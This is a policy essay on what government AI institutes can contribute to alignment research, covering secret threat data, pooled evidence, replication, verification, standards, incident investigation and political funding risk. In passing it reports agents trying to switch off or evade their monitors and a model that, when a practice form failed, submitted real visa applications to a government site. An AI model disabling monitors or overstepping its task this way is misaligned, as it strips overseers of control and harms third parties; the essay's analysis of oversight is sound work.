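If a government concludes that companies and universities are leaving gaps in alignment research, it has to decide which ones to fill. A state can pass laws, keep secrets, and convene rival companies or countries. It sells no models and can fund work that may never make money. How much these advantages help depends on the problem. Several of the problems people propose for institutes are really testing, policy or security work rather than alignment research.

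### Classified knowledge of threats

The AI Security Institute has argued that state bodies are uniquely able to use national-security information in their tests. For instance, an intelligence agency might tell them at which step people trying to make a biological weapon have failed.

A state's access to secret information mostly helps with research on misuse. For alignment, the most useful secrets are probably about how people avoid detection. Government security staff spend years looking for intruders, and they could help build an AI agent that tries to evade a monitor. Institutes would have good reason not to publish such projects, so outsiders can't tell how many exist. Secrecy also stops other researchers from checking or using the results. Training a model to be honest does not obviously require secrets.

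### Evidence that rivals keep to themselves

Each developer mostly sees failures in its own models. Suppose five developers each run 2,000 tests, and each sees one agent try to switch off its monitor. One case in 2,000 is consistent with a true rate from about 0.001% to 0.28%, so each company might dismiss it as a fluke. If the models are similar enough to pool the results, five cases in 10,000 narrow the range to about 0.02% to 0.12%.

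Differences in how companies train their models are useful for alignment research. A developer that trains all its models in much the same way can't easily tell which part of the training causes a fault. An institute that knew how five companies trained their models, and how often each model misbehaved, could guess the cause and test that guess on an open-weight model.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) is a published project that comes close. It examines "monitorability", or how well monitors can catch a misbehaving AI system. The institute's staff tested unreleased models and found that several properties that make systems monitorable were weakening, and they presented this alongside others' findings. A rival company could not easily have done the same, since developers rarely show each other their models before release. Explaining the decline would probably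 require details of training, which companies guard even more closely.

A non-profit such as METR, which has worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, could also pool evidence, but a state could eventually require every developer to contribute.

### Repeating developers' experiments

Much safety testing still happens inside the companies, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. In October 2026 OpenAI described testing its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by advanced agents to evade or disable the monitors. An institute could run the same monitors on incidents OpenAI had never seen, such as those from the institute's own tests. If a monitor caught 95% of OpenAI's incidents but only 60% of the institute's, OpenAI may have tuned it too closely to its own examples.

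Replication can also show that a developer measured the wrong thing. Anthropic argued in November that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real use. An institute could repeat the test behind a published refusal rate, spreading each request over ten messages.

Universities could do some of this replication, but academics get little credit for repeating other people's work, and a developer gains little by confirming a rival's claim. An institute can give the job to permanent staff. The UK institute already checks claims of this kind, though by trying to break developers' safeguards and monitors rather than by repeating their experiments.

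### Theory with no obvious buyer

A government can pay for theory that companies neglect, and it can afford to fund many projects that fail. If each of 60 projects had an independent 3% chance of an important result, there would be about an 84% chance that at least one succeeded. A small non-profit that could afford only one project would probably get no important result.

The Alignment Project and ARIA already fund work of this sort. But this is an argument for a state to fund the research, and it has little bearing on who should do it.

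### Checking that others keep an agreement

Verification here means checking that a company or country is keeping a rule without relying on its word. Countries have done this for nuclear weapons. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (August 2026), Tom Milton proposed that the UK institute set up a team to do it for AI. He writes that Britain once ran mock weapons inspections on its own sensitive sites to see whether it could prove compliance without giving away secrets.

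Suppose several countries agreed that for six months their companies would train no large new models but could go on serving customers. An inspector at a data centre would have to tell training from ordinary use without reading customers' messages or copying the model. One possible method has four steps:

1. The operator logs every request and reply, and seals the log so that nobody can alter it later.
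2. The inspector picks records at random.
3. A machine that both sides trust runs those requests again on the site.
4. If the replies match, the chips probably did the work in the log.

If 1% of the records were false, 500 random checks would have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one.

The inspector must also ask what the chips were doing the rest of the time. If genuine records account for 97% of the capacity of a 100,000-chip site, the equivalent of 3,000 chips is unexplained. That many of the chips assumed in the earlier training estimate could train the same 70-billion-weight model from scratch in about 12 weeks.

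Some training also looks like ordinary use, because in reinforcement learning the chips do much the same work to produce the model's attempts as they do to answer customers. Milton suggests that institute staff could take the role of a cheater and try to disguise what the chips are doing. His company, Amodo, is building a pilot in Sheffield to verify inference, which means running a finished model.

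Governments have a clear advantage in verifying international agreements. They would sign any agreement, and they employ people who know how a hostile state would attack an inspection system. The field is also tiny, with about 15 full-time engineers and less than £15 million spent to date worldwide, by Milton's estimate. Milton would gain from more public spending, but others also support the work. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, urge the American government to speed up development of verification technology so that "mutually distrustful parties" can make agreements, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri have named it as a possible big bet for the UK institute.

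British ministers have promised less. Infosecurity Magazine reported that on 12 October 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, said Britain could develop AI verification by building on its testing expertise and its history of chip design. The magazine described verification broadly, as making sure that AI and its outputs comply with rules and safety standards. That is closer to certifying products than to inspecting a rival country's data centres, and a government could fund one and neglect the other.

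Britain may also be less neutral than it hopes. Burnham has pitched the country as one of the "honest brokers" between nations, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. But the day after Narayan's speech, Britain and Canada agreed to share more information about AI security, according to a statement reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer. They will use the channels of Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States, for sensitive reports. Chinese officials could doubt a British institute's neutrality because of the connections that give it access to secrets.

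### Standards for the G20

Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Among other guardrails, 10 Downing Street proposes that developers report incidents quickly and that independent experts be able to check how they manage risks. The UK institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami.

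AISI published a first view of the most urgent practices on 12 October. It said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and would work with developers on best practice, which might later inform formal standards. The Straits Times reported that Burnham acknowledged the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says Britain can lead on guardrails but needs the United States and China on board.

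Writing standards is policy work, but it depends on research. For example, a standard could require developers to keep their agents monitorable, but inspectors could enforce it only if researchers had worked out how to measure monitorability and what level is safe.

### Investigating serious incidents

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department during tests in May and August. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and used that. The department processed none of the applications.

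An investigator would want to know whether the model mistook the real form for a replacement, which would be a failure of understanding, or knew it was real and carried on, which would be closer to misalignment. To find out, the investigator could rerun the task with the practice form working, then with the real site clearly labelled, then with an instruction to stop if anything failed. The UK institute's staff varied the facts in a similar way after Mythos 5 attacked an outside target.

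Reruns need the same model and set-up. On 16 October three American agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. One is to preserve model weights and test environments as far as investigators need them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies also ask operators to report incidents and near misses to CAISSI and to a centre at the National Security Agency. If companies complied, the American government would have the pooled evidence that no developer has.

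The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits. They do not count cases where an agent obeys an attacker's hidden instructions, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. This separates cases that alignment researchers should study from those that security teams should handle, though investigators may not know which kind they have until they finish.

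A state could have a large advantage in investigating AI incidents because it can give investigators legal powers. Britain's air accident investigators can demand wreckage and records, and they report to prevent accidents rather than to assign blame. AI has no equivalent. The investigations into the Hugging Face breach were voluntary and limited in scope, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Californian officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

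Narayan has promised changes to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covering the reporting and review of serious AI incidents and near misses. The UK institute will also work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the digital department on responding to incidents involving agents. Neal Swaelens, who runs the AI security company Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that the effect of the reporting rules will depend on whom they cover and what counts as an incident. He also pointed out that an OpenAI agent's activity in an Australian Medicare portal went undetected for months. Companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed, so for a reporting law to work, they would also need to monitor their agents properly.

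### Which of these are alignment research

A state is also well suited to comparing models across developers and running large experiments on how AI persuades people, like those AISI has published in *Science*, but institutes already do both as part of their testing.

| Work | State's main advantage | Public activity so far | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using classified knowledge of threats | Secrecy | Institutes work with security agencies on tests | Testing and security |
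| Pooling evidence | Neutrality | UK institute reports findings across models | Testing; alignment research if it compares training methods |
| Replicating safety claims | Neutrality | UK institute attacks developers' safeguards and monitors | Testing; alignment research if the claim is about training |
| Long-shot theory | Patience | UK, Canada and Australia help fund it | Alignment research |
| Verifying agreements | Convening power and secrecy | Narayan has raised it as a possibility | Security and policy |
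| Setting standards | Convening power | UK institute is drafting them | Policy |
| Investigating incidents | Legal powers | UK institute investigated its own | Security at first; alignment research when staff study the cause |

Long-shot theory is the only item that is entirely alignment research, and a state's main contribution to it is money. A state's advantages are greatest in verification and incident investigation, which are mostly about catching rule-breakers or finding out what went wrong. Verification would still be necessary if somebody solved alignment, because an AI agent perfectly aligned with its developer would help the developer break an international agreement if asked.

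Someone who wants a narrow institute could therefore accept most of the work in the table. They would object mainly to the theory, and perhaps to research on training methods if it expanded to include designing better ones.

### Whether the advantages are real without legal powers

A sceptic can reply that most of these advantages are theoretical while developers' cooperation is voluntary. An institute can't pool evidence it doesn't receive or replicate an experiment whose method the developer keeps secret, and it can investigate an accident only as far as the company allows. METR and Apollo Research have negotiated access without state backing, so being a government body isn't yet much of an advantage.

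This objection is strong against pooling, replication and incident investigation, but weak against the other items. Researchers can develop verification methods on public computers such as Isambard-AI, and mathematicians don't need a company's permission to work on debate.

Supporters answer that a state can change the law, which a university or a non-profit can't. "We will legislate wherever necessary", Narayan said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). In a letter that UK Parliament published, a committee asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face incident. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that enough members of the US Congress may support mandatory incident reporting to override a presidential veto. An override would take 67 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will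 have 56.

A British law would probably do less than an American one. Parliament could require developers who sell models in Britain to hand over incident records, but a developer might respond by releasing its newest models there late or not at all. British officials would also find it hard to seize training data held in California, especially if the US government objected.

Legal powers would also help some kinds of research more than others. A law can make a company hand over the logs of an accident, and perhaps a description of how it trained the model, which would be enough for many investigations and replications. But a joint project on a new training method needs the company's researchers to volunteer ideas and admit what has failed, and they may become more guarded if the institute can use what they say against their employer.

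## Whether political change leaves room for long research

One objection to alignment research in a government institute is that politicians will probably stop it before it produces anything useful. A study of debate as an alignment method, for example, might take five years, and in that time a government can change its ministers, priorities and budgets.

Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that a government closes an institute or redirects its work. A three-month test would then have about a 95% chance of finishing undisturbed, a two-year project 64%, and a five-year project 33%. The 20% is invented, but under any constant yearly risk, longer projects are less likely to finish undisturbed.

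The objection holds only if an interrupted project is also worth much less than a finished one, which depends on the research. Theorists who publish each proof as they go leave work that others can continue, but a team that has spent two years training deceptive models and published nothing may leave files that nobody else understands.

Political change is a reason to keep long research out of government institutes only if the research would also be safer somewhere else, and it may not be. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a four-year alignment programme and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had then secured, but it dissolved the team less than a year later. American universities depend heavily on the National Science Foundation (NSF), whose funding the Trump administration wants to cut from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion in 2027, according to the House Science Committee's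 *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Congress rejected large cuts to the science agencies in the 2026 budget, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, and may do so again, but a professor planning a five-year project can't be sure of the money.

### The American centre since 2025

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, left in February 2025, weeks after Trump took office. That June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute and gave it new tasks, which no longer included interpretability research. By March 2026 NIST listed spreading AI through the American economy first among the renamed institute's focus areas.

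Collin Burns became the centre's director in April 2026 but left within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing The Washington Post, reports that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. According to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026), a department official said everyone had understood that Fall's appointment was temporary. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, has been acting director since.

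Burns's removal is a worse sign for alignment research than for testing, because a large share of experienced alignment researchers have worked for a frontier developer, but a testing body can recruit from the security agencies. An administration that treats a past job at Anthropic as disqualifying would find it hard to staff an alignment team.

The White House has also taken more control of the centre. On 12 October CNA carried a report by The Information that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help run it. The administration now planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials said staff had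 been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). This may be a version of the same plan.

Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate AI policy. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, complained that nobody knew whether Clayton's new role would include reviewing advanced models (MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*). If it does, the centre may have to answer to yet another office.

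By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and members of Congress were asking why. Some critics told the Associated Press they feared the administration could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money.

All of this happened to a body that tests models and writes standards, so avoiding alignment research evidently does not keep an institute out of politics. Test results may attract more interference than research does, because a bad result can embarrass a company or a president. Hardly anyone in politics would notice an unfavorable proof about debate, so a government is more likely to neglect alignment research than to censor it.

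But testing is much easier to restart than alignment research. If a new director allowed publication again, the centre could test the latest model and report within weeks, using existing software and methods. It would have gaps in its record and might have to win back the developers' trust. An institute that lost its alignment theorists could need years to recruit others and rebuild what they knew.

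### How much money the centre has

*NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* (Cummings, 2026) mistakenly gives the centre's 2026 budget as $55 million. Congress set aside at least $55 million for all of NIST's AI research and measurement, and only "up to $10,000,000" of that was for the centre, according to the text quoted by Federal Budget IQ.

The centre also received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. NIST's budget officials use a slightly higher figure of $11.0 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). IFP's estimate of about $15 million may include money from elsewhere in the department, but the official documents do not show where that money would come from. On the official figures, a team of 16 people to review developers' safety cases would take about half of the centre's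 budget rather than a third.

The administration, which took "safety" out of the centre's name, has asked to more than double its budget in 2027. The House Science Committee says the request would bring the budget to $27 million, while Gates and Szakal say $28 million. The higher figure probably includes about $0.9 million of routine adjustments to NIST's AI budget that the lower one leaves out. The request would also pay for 34 new AI posts. The money is for evaluating models and publishing the results, and the request specifies nothing for alignment.

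Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by mid-November, and the government was running on a temporary funding measure due to expire on 11 December (The Vanguard USA, *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request*, 2026). The 2026 budget had passed in January, more than three months into the financial year. A five-year project at the centre would have to keep its funding through at least five budget rounds like these.

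Short government jobs pose a similar problem. Kratsios told Congress that he wants talented people to come to the centre for "tours of duty", since they can earn far more in industry. If a tour lasts two years, a five-year project would need three successive teams. Testing suits that arrangement better, because it starts over with each new model.

### Britain under three prime ministers

The UK institute has worked under three prime ministers. Keir Starmer replaced Rishi Sunak in July 2024, and Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026. Testing continued throughout, and most of the alignment work began after Starmer took office. Under him, the institute opened its alignment and control teams and launched the Alignment Project. Burnham moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, and his government has since given it more money.

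Starmer's government narrowed the remit when it renamed the institute, but there is no sign that a minister ever cut alignment research. An unannounced cut would be hard to detect, though, because the institute does not publish how much it spends on each kind of work.

The programme's worst setbacks had causes other than political change. The alignment team's best-known members left to found a non-profit, and the second round of grants did not open in 2026. The institute's leadership has also changed faster than the government. Different directors wrote its annual reviews in 2024 and 2025, and two new directors signed the letter to Burnham in 2026. Its senior staff often have two-year appointments. For a British researcher planning a five-year project, colleagues leaving is probably a bigger risk than elections.

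Political change has not yet severely tested Britain's institute. Neither Labour nor the Conservatives treated it as the other party's project, whereas in Washington "AI safety" had become associated with Biden. On 30 November, Prime Minister Burnham publicly repeated the institute's warning to a parliamentary committee, the Associated Press (2026) reported. That makes it hard for him to close the institute soon afterward, though a successor might find it easier.

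### The Environmental Protection Agency's research office

The US Environmental Protection Agency was founded in 1970 and had its own research arm almost from the start. By 2025 that arm, the Office of Research and Development, employed about 1,500 people. They studied air pollution, drinking water and the dangers of chemicals, and the agency used their findings in writing rules.

In March 2025, leaked plans showed that the Trump administration meant to abolish the EPA's research office and keep at most half of its staff. Lawsuits over mass layoffs held up cuts across the government until 8 July, when the Supreme Court let the administration go ahead while the cases continued. Ten days later, the EPA announced that it was closing the office. It moved some of the scientists to the offices that write rules and others to a smaller science office under the agency's head.

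The administration announced the closure of the EPA's half-century-old research arm only about four months after the plan leaked. The EPA was also cutting other staff, but its regulatory offices survived. This supports the view that research is more exposed than an agency's everyday work.

The comparison is less worrying for alignment research in one respect. The EPA's scientists produced evidence for rules that cost companies money, and chemical manufacturers had long attacked some of their assessments. A theorist's proof about debate imposes no costs on companies. That could change if governments began to write rules that relied on alignment research, as many of its supporters hope they will.

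### What might protect long research

A president can't abolish a body alone if Congress created it by law. The Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centres that advises small manufacturers, has existed in law since 1988. The administration wants to end it in 2027 and cut the 89 NIST posts that support it. Congress gave it $175 million for 2026 and barred any cut in the number of centres, and the House's draft budget for 2027 keeps the same sum. The law has protected the network so far because Congress keeps funding it, and members have centres across the country to defend, which an alignment laboratory would not give them.

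Representative Jay Obernolte wants to give the AI centre a similar basis. He told a hearing that it was "unhealthy for us to have every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency", MeriTalk reported. His bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, less than the administration has requested for 2027 alone. He proposed raising this to $100 million but withdrew the amendment because he could not yet say how much the centre needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

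The bill covers research on measurement and standards, so it would do little for alignment work. It also wouldn't stop a president from replacing the director. The 2026 spending law already required agencies to give 45 days' notice of layoffs and get approval before cutting any listed programme, but the centre still lost two directors and stopped publishing that year.

An arm's-length body has its own board, and ministers do not run it day to day, but they can still threaten to cut its funding. When Parliament created ARIA, the British research funder, in 2022, it barred ministers from dissolving the agency for ten years. The Alan Turing Institute, a charity, has less protection. In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told it to concentrate on defence and national security and suggested that its future funding might depend on its doing so. Its chief executive announced her resignation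 that September.

Multi-year grants commit money before the next election. The first Alignment Project grants continued after Burnham replaced Starmer and abolished the department that had launched the fund. But in spring 2025 the NSF cancelled more than 1,000 grants, many of them on diversity or misinformation, because they no longer matched the agency's priorities. Courts later restored some. Even a long grant gives a researcher little protection if the agreement lets the funder withdraw whenever its priorities change.

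International co-funding spreads the risk of one government withdrawing. The United States left ITER, the planned international fusion reactor, in 1999 and rejoined in 2003. In the meantime, the remaining partners kept the project going by adopting a cheaper design. The Alignment Project has Canadian and Australian backers, but the UK institute runs the competition, and their money did not lead to a second round when Britain held back. Co-funding would protect the research better if the partners could continue without the host.

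Governments can also pay a contractor to run a laboratory. The University of California ran Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, for the Atomic Energy Commission. The laboratory kept running after Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and after the agency that replaced it closed in 1977. Its scientists worked for the university, so they kept their jobs when Washington reorganised the agencies. This arrangement does not protect staff from funding cuts. In May 2025 the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, also run by a contractor, laid off 114 people, citing federal instructions and budget changes.

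In most of these cases, the research depended on the government continuing to fund it. The surest protection is therefore to hand over all the money at the start, for example as an endowment to a university or non-profit. The Alignment Project instead pays most grantees monthly in arrears, which protects taxpayers if a project fails but leaves good projects vulnerable to funding cuts. A government could pay for two years in advance and make the rest conditional on results, but a later minister could then stop the project halfway.

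### If only the next few years matter

One reply to the whole objection is that AI is moving too fast for five-year plans. Burnham told the parliamentary committee that the prospect of AI building better AI without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". If so, the most important alignment research may be whatever people can finish in the next two or three years. At the invented 20% annual risk of disruption, a two-year project would be about twice as likely to finish undisturbed as a five-year one. A British team that started now could probably finish before the next general election, which is due by August 2029.

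The reply is less convincing for Washington, where the disruption has come in the middle of a presidential term. A researcher who joined the American centre in January 2025 would have worked under at least four directors or acting directors by the end of July 2026.

A short horizon also weakens the case for some of the research that supporters want governments to fund. Theory that will take ten years to become a usable method would arrive too late, and a new law or arm's-length laboratory might too. A grant competition that takes seven months to choose its winners would use up about a fifth of a three-year window. The money would do more good with existing teams, such as the UK institute's own staff and the grantees it has already chosen.

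Nobody knows which time horizon is right for alignment research. A government could hedge by giving its own staff projects that produce results within a year or two and paying outsiders in advance for slower theoretical work. If a hostile minister then closed the institute's alignment team, most of the long-term research would continue.
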